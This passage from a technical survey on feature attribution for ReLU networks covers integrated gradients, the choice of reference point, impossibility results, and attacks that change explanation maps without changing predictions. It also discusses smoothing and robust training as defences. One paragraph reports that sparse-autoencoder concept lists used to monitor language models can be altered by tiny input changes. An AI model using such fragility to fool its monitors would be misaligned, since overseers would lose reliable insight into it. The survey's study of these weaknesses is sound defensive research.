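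ExactLine cuts the line much as Hanin and Rolnick's region-counting method does, but it finds the crossings for a whole layer at a time. It also handles max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest value in each small window, by cutting the line wherever a different value becomes the largest. Once the line is cut, one gradient from the middle of each piece is enough to compute integrated gradients exactly. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the algorithm often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

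They applied it to three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with a black image as the reference. For the sampled version they followed the usual advice, which is to increase the number of samples until the attributions add up to roughly the difference in output. They also measured how many samples would bring the error down to 5 percent:

| Network | Exact gradients needed | Error of the usual approximation | Samples for 5% error | Same, trapezoidal rule |
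|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 25% | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 24% | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 45% | 269 | 223 |

The usual check fails because it tests only the total, and errors in different pixels can cancel. In the loan network, for example, with 100 samples starting at $(0,0)$, the last one lies 99 percent of the way to $B$, just before the boundary. All the samples therefore have $A$'s gradient, and the computed attributions are $(0.60,0)$. Their total is within 4 percent of the correct 0.58, but the negative attribution of $x_2$ is missing.

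The trapezoidal rule, which gives the first and last samples half weight, usually needed fewer samples, although each network had images for which it was worse. A small number of samples was sometimes accurate by luck (five could work well where four or six did not), so Sotoudeh and Thakur required the error to stay low as they added up to five more samples. The averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 samples, which makes sampling look somewhat more efficient than it was.

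A few hundred samples are still enough for most images, even when the line crosses thousands of regions. This fits Gamba and colleagues' finding that the number of regions on a path is a weak predictor of how much the output bends. Users can therefore fix sampling error by running ExactLine, or by using it on test images to calibrate the number of samples. More computation would not remove the difference between $(0.588,-0.008)$ and $(0.40,1.18)$, however, because both are exact.

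### Averaging outputs instead of slopes

Taimeskhanov and Garreau derive a general formula for another family of attributions, which average the network's outputs. They assume that the attribution is linear in the model and that a small change in the model's output everywhere changes the attribution only slightly. The user chooses a weighting $\mu$ of the input space for each feature $j$ and input $x$. If the network computes $a_P\cdot y+b_P$ in region $P$, then

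$$\phi_j(x)=\sum_P \mu(P)\,\big(a_P\cdot m_P+b_P\big),$$

where $\mu(P)$ is the total weight in the region and $m_P$ is its weighted centre. Each region contributes the value of its linear function at its centre, including the constant $b_P$.

One weighting fixes the explained feature and spreads the others evenly from 0 to 1. For $x_1$ at $B$, we fix $x_1=0.60$ and vary $x_2$. The part below $x_2=0.4$ has weight 0.4 and an output of 0.6 at its centre. The part above has weight 0.6 and an output of 0 at its centre, $(0.60,0.70)$. The attribution is therefore 0.24, the average score of applicants with $x_1=0.60$. The same calculation for $x_2$ gives 0.33 at $B$ and 0.35 at $A$, so its attribution changes little across the boundary.

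The formula does not cover the gradient or integrated gradients, because it assumes that small changes in the model have small effects on the explanation. These methods break that assumption, since a ripple in the output can be too shallow to notice and still have steep slopes. For the methods the formula does cover, the weighting serves as the reference point, and the user still has to choose the weighting. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also show that requiring completeness without a reference point leads to a contradiction.

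### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Even with a known reference point, an attribution may not show what would happen if a feature changed, which is what people usually want to know. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used version of Shapley values that often takes the training data as its reference.

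The problem appears even in models with one input. Let the reference point be 0 and the input 1. The first model is $f(x)=x$. The second rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1.1 at $x=0.9$ and then falls with a slope of $-1$. Both models output 0 at the reference point and 1 at the input, so by completeness the attribution is 1 for each. Yet raising $x$ slightly above 1 increases the first model's output and decreases the second's.

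The general proof uses the same construction, a model that depends on only one feature and can have any chosen behaviour near the input. By completeness and linearity, that feature's attribution equals the model's output at the input minus its average output over the reference. Changing the model elsewhere on the reference changes this average without affecting the behaviour near the input, so any attribution can occur with any local behaviour.

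Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that uses only the attribution to decide between two behaviours, for example whether the output rises or falls. *Sensitivity* is the chance of recognising one behaviour correctly, and *specificity* is the chance of recognising the other, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

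Guessing by coin flip already achieves equality. The theorem assumes that some of the reference lies outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the set of possible models includes the bent functions used in the proof, which have only two linear pieces outside that neighbourhood. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem is unsurprising because it only shows that a linear explanation can't capture a model with many linear pieces. That description doesn't fit the proof, which works with very few pieces. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves its own failure results for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends attributing to groups of features instead.

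A more serious limitation is that the theorem describes the worst case. It shows that a user who knows only the type of network can't rule out the models in the proof, but not that training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add a result about averages. In the family $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the attribution at $x=1$ has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time for a range of reference distributions.

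They also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks and 20 test examples for each. For each feature, they made 20 altered copies of the example, moving the feature by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction, and recorded the true effect on the output. They then checked whether they could predict from the attributions which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

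The tabular result is more informative, because the image test treated single pixels as features, while a person looking at a map usually cares about whole areas. The image test therefore doesn't show that the maps are useless for locating an object. The gradient's advantage on tabular data also comes partly from the task, which concerned small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that using the gradient gives perfect answers in such tasks if the changes are small enough.

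$B$ is an ordinary example of the problem, since integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ give $x_1$ a positive attribution although raising $x_1$ lowers the score.

To learn how a model responds to changes in its input, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with more than 90 percent probability and no false alarms, whether a model reacts to small changes in a group of ten features. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. When only one input feature of a ReLU network changes, however, the altered inputs all lie on one line, so ExactLine can find the exact largest and smallest outputs over the whole range.

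### How much the choice of reference changes a benchmark

Sundararajan and colleagues justified using a reference point by comparing attribution to blame. When we blame a cause, we compare what happened with what would have happened without it, so an attribution needs an input that represents absence. They recommended one for which the network's score is near zero, such as a black image in object recognition. But a black pixel is identical to the same pixel in a black reference, so it gets no attribution, even if it belongs to a black cat that the network recognised.

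In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice matters on 500 ImageNet photographs with the classifier ResNet18. They ranked the pixels by attribution and scored the ranking with DiffID, which compares the network's confidence as the top-ranked pixels are added with its confidence as they are removed. A higher score means a better ranking.

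| Method | Black image | Average colour | Blurred copy of the photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the black reference image with a blurred copy nearly doubles the score of integrated gradients. It also changes how the methods rank, since integrated gradients score clearly lower than the guided version with the black image but higher with the blurred one. Comparing attribution methods using only one reference point can therefore be misleading.

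The guided and spectral versions change the path instead of the reference. The guided version first changes the pixels with the smallest gradients. The spectral version, which Kim and colleagues propose, separates the difference between the photograph and the reference into components and adds the dominant ones first, so broad shapes usually appear before fine texture. Completeness holds along any such path, so it can't determine which path is right. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with the reference $(0,0)$. The straight line gives all the credit to $x_1$, whereas changing one feature at a time and averaging over the two orders gives each feature half. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

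The spectral version was the least sensitive to the reference, with a spread of 0.03 compared with 0.15 for integrated gradients. But individual maps can change even when the score is stable, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs a fixed reference.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) describes other methods that replace the single reference by averaging over references from the training data, building a set of references or weighting candidates by suitability. Averaging reduces the influence of any one choice, but it can mix incompatible attributions. At $B$, averaging over $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ gives $x_2$ an attribution of 0.59, which is far from both of the values that the references give separately, $-0.008$ and $1.18$.

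Their own method, FRInGe, uses the network's predictions to define the reference. It changes the original image step by step toward a version for which the network gives every class the same probability, adding up gradients along the way. The target can also be a tie between two chosen classes, which helps explain why the network scored one above the other. The attributions account for the difference between the original image and the final one. The search may stop before it reaches the target, so anyone reading the attribution map also needs to see the final image. In tests on six ImageNet classifiers, FRInGe clearly improved one measure of quality and was only competitive on the others.

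### Compared with what?

A high score on a benchmark may be the wrong criterion for choosing a reference, because each reference states a different question. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, make this case with a climate model. They trained a small ReLU network on simulated maps of annual temperature. From one map it estimates the part of the global average temperature that is due to outside influences such as greenhouse gases, without the random variation between years. For the 2022 map from one simulation, the network's estimate was 15.4°C. They explained this number with four reference maps:

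| Reference map | Network's output | Difference to explain | Areas with the largest attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | 15.4°C | Most of the globe between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | $-0.3$°C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | $-2.6$°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

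When the reference is the zero map, which never occurred in the training data, the attributions explain why the Earth isn't at freezing point, and they highlight the warm latitudes. When the reference is the map for 1850–1880, they explain what has warmed since then. A climate scientist would probably want the second explanation and could easily mistake the first for it. Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same reference, so the differences came from the choice of reference rather than the method.

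Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that users should always declare the reference and use the same one when they compare methods. This applies even to a linear model, where the contribution of a feature is $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$ and the familiar $w_ix_i$ assumes a reference of zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) gives similar advice and notes that methods without an explicit reference still have an implicit one. For example, if the inputs are deviations from the long-term average, gradient times input measures contributions relative to average conditions.

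The same view appears in earlier work on Shapley values. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that the person who receives the explanation should choose the reference deliberately, because an attribution explains why the model gave this prediction rather than another. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the average prediction, a common reference, may be an outcome that no real input would produce.

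On this view, the two maps from Kindermans and colleagues' networks don't contradict each other, because one compares the digit with an all-black image and the other with an all-white one. The error is presenting them as answers to the same question. The reply also resolves the disagreement at $B$. This applicant's score comes from $x_1$ relative to an applicant with 0 in both fields, and mostly from a low $x_2$ relative to an applicant with 1 in both.

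The reply is convincing for comparisons, but it does not answer the objection from Bilodeau and colleagues. An applicant who wants to know what to change is asking about inputs near $B$, and attributions from a distant reference can suggest the wrong change even if the bank declares the reference clearly. Declaring the reference also doesn't prevent the bank from choosing a convenient one. A bank that wanted $x_2$ to look irrelevant could truthfully report that it used $(0,0)$. A reviewer can prevent this by choosing the reference, such as a typical approved applicant, before seeing any attributions.

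## Small input changes that alter the explanation and leave the prediction

Even if a reviewer fixes the reference point in advance, the applicant can change the explanation by slightly changing the input. Suppose the applicant at $A=(0.60,\,0.39)$ reports 0.62 for $x_1$ instead of 0.60. At the new point, $C=(0.62,\,0.39)$, the score is $2-0.62-0.78=0.60$, the same as at $A$, so a reviewer who monitors only the scores would not notice the change. But $C$ lies on the other side of the region boundary, where the gradient is $(-1,-2)$ instead of $(1,0)$.

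A little algebra is enough to find $C$ in a network with two units. Two groups of researchers have found similar points close to ordinary photographs in classifiers with about 150,000 inputs.

### How far the explanations moved

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) started with 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional classifier, labelled correctly. They explained each prediction with the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a reference image backwards through the network. They then used an optimiser to find changes of at most 8 brightness levels per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 255) that altered the explanation as much as possible without altering the label.

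For comparison, they also moved every pixel up or down by 8 levels at random. On average, fewer than 300 of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for all three methods. Two unrelated rankings of about 50,000 pixels would share only about 20 of their top 1,000, so the rankings before and after the noise still partly agreed. The overall shape of the maps also changed little. This is a reason not to trust the rank of a single pixel, but it is weaker evidence against the map as a whole.

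The optimised changes altered the explanations much more, because they could move the whole highlighted area. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they shifted the emphasis of all three maps to a cloud above the truck without significantly changing the network's confidence in its label. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three to alter, as expected of a method that averages over many regions.

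The truck is a single example, and Ghorbani and colleagues give no average for changes aimed at a chosen part of the image. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) measured such targeted changes in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. They altered photographs so that the explanation would match a map chosen beforehand, usually the explanation of a different photograph. For example, they gave a picture of a dog the explanation map of a cat. They tested six explanation methods on VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier, using 100 photographs for each method. The new maps closely resembled the targets, and the altered photographs were hard to tell from the originals. The network's label didn't change for any photograph, and its output typically changed by about 0.001. Results on three other networks were comparable.

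The six methods included the plain gradient and PatternAttribution, the two that had given the same maps after both constant shifts in Kindermans and colleagues' experiment. Passing that test therefore does not protect a method against altered inputs. Unlike Kindermans and colleagues, Dombrowski and colleagues left the network unchanged and altered only the photograph.

The gradient of a fixed ReLU network can change only by a limited amount, because the network has finitely many regions and therefore finitely many gradients. Sarpong and Commey summarise the two papers as showing that attributions can change by an arbitrarily large amount, which is too strong for these gradients. Dombrowski and colleagues could, however, choose almost freely what picture the attribution map displayed.

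Ghorbani and colleagues found the same problem with influence functions, which explain a prediction by ranking the training examples that contributed most to it. They tested a network that tells roses from sunflowers. When they changed each pixel of an image by at most 8 levels, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

### Why the explanation can turn while the output stays the same

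The inputs that have the same output as $x$ form a curve in two dimensions, like a contour line on a map, and a $(d-1)$-dimensional surface in $d$ dimensions. A small step along this surface does not change the output, so the gradient is perpendicular to the surface at every point. An input change that preserves the output must stay on the surface or very near it, and the direction of the gradient then turns exactly as fast as the surface bends.

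Dombrowski and colleagues turn this observation into a bound. They use the gradient scaled to length 1, $n(x)=\nabla f(x)/\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert$, because rescaling does not affect the relative importance of the pixels. The *curvature* of a curve is the angle, in radians, through which its perpendicular turns per unit of length. A circle of radius $r$ has curvature $1/r$. A surface can bend differently in different directions, and its *principal curvatures* are the values along a special set of perpendicular directions that includes the most strongly bent one. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value in the neighbourhood, then for two points $p$ and $q$ on the surface

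$$\lVert n(p)-n(q)\rVert\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\;d(p,q),$$

where $d(p,q)$ is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface.

The proof adds up how much the gradient turns along that path. Up to sign, the curvature in a direction $u$ along the surface is the second derivative of the output in that direction divided by the length of the gradient. The same second derivative therefore turns a short gradient more than a long one, so the theorem has to assume that the gradient's length never falls below some minimum.

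The distance along the surface can also be much greater than the straight-line distance. From $A$, the contour of inputs with a score of 0.60 runs straight up to $(0.60,\,0.40)$, turns sharply and comes back down to $C$. This path is 0.032 long, although $A$ and $C$ are only 0.02 apart. On a strongly folded surface, two nearly identical images can be far apart along the surface, so the gradient can change direction more between them.

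In a ReLU network, the surface is flat inside each region, so its curvature there is zero. All the turning happens at the region boundaries, where the surface has creases of zero width. In the loan network, the contour turns by 117 degrees at the single point $(0.60,\,0.40)$. For the bound to hold between $A$ and $C$, $\lambda_{\max}$ would have to be at least 53. The points $(0.600,\,0.399)$ and $(0.602,\,0.399)$ also score 0.60 but lie ten times closer to the crease, so they would require a value ten times as large. Pairs can be arbitrarily close to the crease, so no finite value works for all of them.

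The jump in the gradient is limited, though. When $h_2$ switches on, the gradient changes by $(-2,-2)$, a vector of length 2.83. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, derive a bound for ReLU networks that depends only on the weights. Such a bound can limit how much the explanation changes, but it can't shrink to zero as two inputs approach each other, because the jump stays the same size.

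Katende (2025), in *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning*, proves a parallel result about the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights. Although this is not a theorem about explanations, the mechanism is the same. For a network with one unit, he compares two settings of the weights on either side of the point where the unit switches. The gradient is zero on one side and has a fixed nonzero size on the other, however close the two settings are, so the ratio of the change in the gradient to the change in the weights has no upper limit. He also proves that if smooth units replace the ReLU, the smallest upper limit on this ratio grows without bound as the units approach a ReLU. A stability guarantee for a smoothed copy therefore does not carry over to the original network. Katende adds that a network can still behave stably in practice, because the gradient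 is well behaved as long as no unit switches.

### Why many inputs make it easier

In a wide network, one crease turns the gradient by only a few degrees or less, and Zhang and Wu found that gradients stay similar over short distances in random directions. A small change that replaces the whole explanation therefore has to combine many small effects. Ghorbani and colleagues show why a large number of inputs makes this possible. Their simplest model is $S=g(w\cdot x)$, with a smooth function $g$. A change $\delta$ in the input alters every component of the gradient by the same relative amount, approximately

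$$\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}\;w\cdot\delta .$$

If a change $\delta$ moves each of $d$ inputs by at most $\varepsilon$, then $w\cdot\delta$ can reach $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. For a weight vector of fixed length, this sum typically grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image, so $w\cdot\delta$ can be about seven times as large for the same $\varepsilon$. Consistent with this, Ghorbani and colleagues found that explanations of CIFAR-10 images were harder to change.

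In this model, however, the features that matter most can't change, because the gradient always points along $w$. Changing the explanation also changes the prediction, since both depend on $w\cdot x$. With several hidden units, the gradient is a sum of different vectors, and a change in the input can alter their relative weights. Ghorbani and colleagues show for a two-layer network that the input direction that most changes the gradient is generally different from the one that most changes the output. They found similar differences in a trained CIFAR-10 network. These differences make it possible to change the explanation while keeping the prediction.

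### Rounding off the creases

Dombrowski and colleagues' first remedy replaces each ReLU with a *softplus* unit when computing the explanation:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\ln\!\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big).$$

The slope of the softplus function, $1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, rises gradually from 0 to 1, whereas the slope of a ReLU jumps. The parameter $\beta$ controls how sharp the bend is, and a very large $\beta$ gives nearly a ReLU. For a softplus network, the largest curvature is at most $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the weights and on the minimum length of the gradient. Halving $\beta$ halves this bound if the constant stays the same.

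The original network still makes the prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a $\beta$ of about 1 worked well for their classifiers. When they lowered $\beta$ for a manipulated photograph, its explanation again resembled that of the unaltered photograph.

Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input has much the same effect. *SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced this method to make the maps look cleaner, and researchers considered its resistance to manipulation only later. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), the noise usually has a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values.

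For a single ReLU unit, SmoothGrad averages the slope over noisy copies of the input. The slope is 1 in copies where the unit is on and 0 where it is off, so the average is the share of copies in which the unit is on. This share rises smoothly with the pre-activation, as the slope of a softplus unit does, and the two are identical for one particular bell-shaped noise distribution. Dombrowski and colleagues prove the equivalence only for a network with one layer, but they observed that the two methods produce similar-looking maps in deeper networks. Softplus takes less computation because it needs one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

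At $A$ and $B=(0.60,\,0.41)$, suppose the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 0.1. The unit $h_1$ is on in practically every copy, because $x_1$ is six standard deviations above zero. The noise in $x_1+x_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.141, and the pre-activation of $h_2$ is $-0.01$ at $A$ and $+0.01$ at $B$. So $h_2$ is on in 47.2 percent of the copies of $A$ and 52.8 percent of the copies of $B$. The averaged gradient at $A$, which equals the result of the Gaussian variant of LIME, is

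$$(1,0)-2\times0.472\times(1,1)\approx(0.06,\,-0.94).$$

| Noise in each feature | Averaged gradient at $A$ | Averaged gradient at $B$ | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(-1,\ -2)$ | $-0.45$ |
| 0.01 | $(0.52,\ -0.48)$ | $(-0.52,\ -1.52)$ | $0.40$ |
| 0.1 | $(0.06,\ -0.94)$ | $(-0.06,\ -1.06)$ | $0.99$ |

Softplus units with $\beta=11.3$ give the same results as the last row to two decimal places. The two applicants now have nearly the same explanation, so reporting 0.39 instead of 0.41 no longer has any advantage.

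### What the smoothing costs

The averaged gradients lie almost halfway between the two regions' slopes, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,-2)$, and match neither. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* points out that they are the exact gradients of a different function, the network's average output over the noise. At $A$ that function is 0.50, while the applicant's actual score is 0.60. With less noise the function comes closer to the network, but the two explanations start to disagree again, as the row for 0.01 shows.

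The averaged gradient's usefulness depends on the question. At $A$, raising $x_2$ by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.18, and lowering $x_2$ by 0.1 leaves it unchanged. The averaged slope predicts a change of 0.09 in either direction, which is correct as an average but wrong in both cases. The averaged slope for $x_1$ is more misleading. Its value of 0.06 makes $x_1$ look almost irrelevant because slopes of $+1$ and $-1$ nearly cancel. In fact, raising $x_1$ by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.08 and lowering it by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.10, so the applicant is already close to the best value.

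Mehrpanah and colleagues measured how much detail smoothing removes from the gradient maps of image classifiers, using expected frequency as their measure of graininess. For a ReLU network trained on photographs, SmoothGrad lowered the map's expected frequency by 27 percent. For a network trained with softplus units, whose map was much smoother to begin with, the reduction was only about 3 percent. A reader of the smoothed map would therefore miss more of the ReLU network's behaviour. Expected frequency is only a summary, though, and two maps with the same value can highlight different pixels.

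*AdaptGrad* (2024) notes that SmoothGrad's noisy copies can also contain pixel values outside the valid range, and argues that these copies add noise to the explanation. A black pixel has the value 0, so its brightness is negative in half of the copies. Such values never occur in training, so the network's slopes there are a poor guide to its behaviour on real images.

A smoothed copy of the network may not be a working classifier. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, replaced the ReLUs of a trained ResNet50 with softplus units. The explanations became almost impossible to change, but accuracy fell from 77 to 10 percent, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The result depends on how much they smoothed the units, so it does not rule out every use of softplus. In Dombrowski and colleagues' scheme,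 the original network would still make the predictions and the smoothed copy would supply only the explanations, so users would not notice the copy's loss of accuracy. Anyone using this remedy should check how well the smoothed copy predicts.

Smoothing also doesn't make manipulation impossible. Someone who knows about the smoothing can try to manipulate the smoothed explanation directly. Dombrowski and colleagues found this substantially harder for both softplus and SmoothGrad, but they did not prove that such attempts must fail.

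### Whether the method or the network is fragile

Ghorbani and colleagues raise an objection to calling these explanations broken. The gradient is supposed to measure how the output responds to tiny changes at one input, and it does so correctly at both the original image and the altered one. If the two gradients differ, the network responds differently to tiny changes at the two images, so the fragility is a property of the network.

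*ExSum* (2022) makes the same point with a decision tree that branches on whether an input's second feature is above or below a threshold. Two inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature can reach separate subtrees that use entirely different features. Correct explanations for the two inputs then have to differ, and *ExSum* concludes that "Robustness generally conflicts with correctness." *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) likewise separates a model's sensitivity from that of its explanation. If the model is too sensitive, a faithful explanation will be sensitive too.

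Others attribute the variation to the explanation method, or at least doubt that it means anything. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes abrupt changes in the gradient as often meaningless artefacts of piecewise linearity, although it concedes that the noise might reflect real features of the model. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that sharper kinks in the units make the maps grainier, even though the explanation method stayed the same, which supports the view that the noise reflects the model.

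But the objection justifies the gradient only as a description of the effect of tiny changes. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) considers how well an explanation predicts the effect of larger, meaningful changes. It proves that the worst error near an input is at least the sensitivity of the explanation minus that of the model. An explanation that changes much more than the model does must therefore be inaccurate somewhere nearby.

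This happens at $A$ and $C$. According to the gradient, $x_1$ should be raised at $A$ and lowered at $C$, but making either change by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.08. The method gives the correct local slope but the wrong answer to the applicant's question of how to raise the score. The user's mistake is to apply the slope across a crease in the network's function, beyond the region where the slope holds.

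A stable explanation is not necessarily a good one. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) observes that an explanation that is the same for every input has zero sensitivity but is meaningless. For example, a bank could show every applicant the same two numbers as an explanation, and no change to the input would alter them.

### Making the network itself less fragile

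If the network is the source of the fragility, the more direct remedy is to train a different one. Dombrowski and colleagues' 2020 paper combines three measures: a penalty on large weights, softplus units from the start of training, and a penalty on the second derivatives of the output. They tested the resulting networks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with random noise at 2.5 percent of the pixel range, which is about six grey levels. The correlations between the explanations before and after adding noise were as follows:

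| | Ordinary ReLU network | Network trained with all three measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The 0.32 for the ordinary gradient is consistent with the high similarities that Zhang and Wu reported, because this noise moves an image roughly 14 times as far. Very strong settings of the three measures lowered accuracy, but moderate settings reduced it only slightly.

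The last two methods in the table, which pass the score backwards through the network with modified rules, look the most reliable, but some of their stability may come from not depending on the model, like the bank's fixed pair of numbers. Dombrowski and colleagues cite work showing that many methods of this type fail tests of whether they depend on the model's weights. The tests in the table used random noise, so they don't show how the methods would hold up against a deliberate search, and Dombrowski and colleagues' 2019 experiments had manipulated the explanations from both methods.

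Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour did use a deliberate search in their 2026 comparison. They measured the largest change they could find in the direction of the gradient, on a scale from 0 for the same direction to 2 for the opposite one. The changes to the image averaged far less than one grey level per pixel. These are the results for ResNet50 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity of the gradient |
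|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
| Softplus units added after training | 10% | 0.00 |
| Softplus units throughout training | 75% | 0.10 |
| Penalty on large input gradients | 84% | 0.11 |
| Training on adversarially altered images | 78% | 0.21 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |

An average sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to turning the gradient by about 35 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. Training with the gradient penalty took around four times as long as training the ordinary network, while the high learning rate added no training time. Large training steps are unstable where the loss curves sharply as a function of the weights, so training tends to settle where the loss is flatter. The paper argues that flatness with respect to the weights also leads to flatness with respect to the inputs.

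Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about region boundaries. Its explanations are of the logarithm of the class probability, which curves even inside a region, so some of the measured sensitivity is unrelated to the boundaries. The search also penalised changes in the network's output only weakly. In image transformers, the improvements often did not carry over to explanations that use attention weights, which set how much each image patch draws on the others.

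Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify deliberately altered images correctly, also makes its saliency maps sparser, so they highlight fewer pixels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows that this happens because the usual form of the training acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the input gradients, which pushes many of them towards zero. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) finds that the sparser maps withstand random noise better but are sometimes brittle, and adds smoothing inside the network to make them more coherent.

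In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) trained networks to have gradients that match easily readable maps, and found that the predictions became harder to change. They do not offer the method as a practical defence because it needs an adversarially trained network to supply the maps. The result suggests that unstable explanations and unstable predictions partly share a cause.

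All these methods produce a new network, and a clean map from the retrained classifier does not explain the old classifier's decisions. For a model already in use, the overseer can use only the original gradient, a smoothed version of it, or direct tests of how the output changes.

### Consequences for someone overseeing a model

Because the prediction stays the same, checks on a model's outputs can't reveal this kind of manipulation. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. The map could direct the needle to the wrong place even if the diagnosis is correct. In a 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues describe a dispute over a decision, in which a user alters the input to make it seem that the model relied on a forbidden feature, which would discredit a sound decision.

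A reviewer can compute the gradient at several slightly altered copies of the input and look at the individual results before averaging them. Around $A$, about half of the copies would give $(1,0)$ and half $(-1,-2)$, which reveals the crease that the average of $(0.06,-0.94)$ hides. A wide spread shows that the explanation holds for only a very small neighbourhood. This is useful to know about the model, though it doesn't prove that anyone has tampered with the input, since ordinary images can show a wide spread too.

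*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help evaluators find faithful ones. Checking for robustness is a reasonable way to rule out explanations that depend on incidental details of the input. But choosing among methods by robustness alone would favour the ones that respond least to the model, so evaluators also need to test whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour.

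Recent work has found the same weakness outside ordinary image classification. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) altered the explanation maps, but not the predictions, of models that match images with text. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (2026) did the same for models that distinguish real from fake recordings. Unconstrained changes to the audio were easy to hear, however, so a listener would be more likely to notice the manipulation than someone looking at an altered photograph.

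In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which translate a language model's internal activations into a list of concepts that people can recognise. In most of the scenarios they tried, tiny changes to the input could alter the list while hardly changing the model's activations. Ghorbani and colleagues' defence of the gradient does not apply here, because the fragility is in the autoencoder, not the model. Li and colleagues conclude that these lists may be unsuitable for monitoring and oversight without further processing.

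## Explanations far from the training data

The altered photographs stayed close to ordinary ones, and their explanations changed because region boundaries were near. Far enough from the training data, a ReLU network has no more boundaries to cross. The explanation of an *off-distribution input*, one unlike the training inputs, can therefore be exact and extremely stable even when nothing in the training data supports the prediction.

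### One last region on almost every ray

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, so that $\alpha x$ moves away from the origin along a straight ray. Their proof has five steps:

1. The network has finitely many units and therefore finitely many activation regions, all of them convex.
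2. A ray can't leave a convex region and return to it, because the stretch between the two visits would have to lie in the region too. So the ray enters each region at most once.
3. The ray therefore crosses only finitely many boundaries. After the last crossing it stays in one unbounded region forever.
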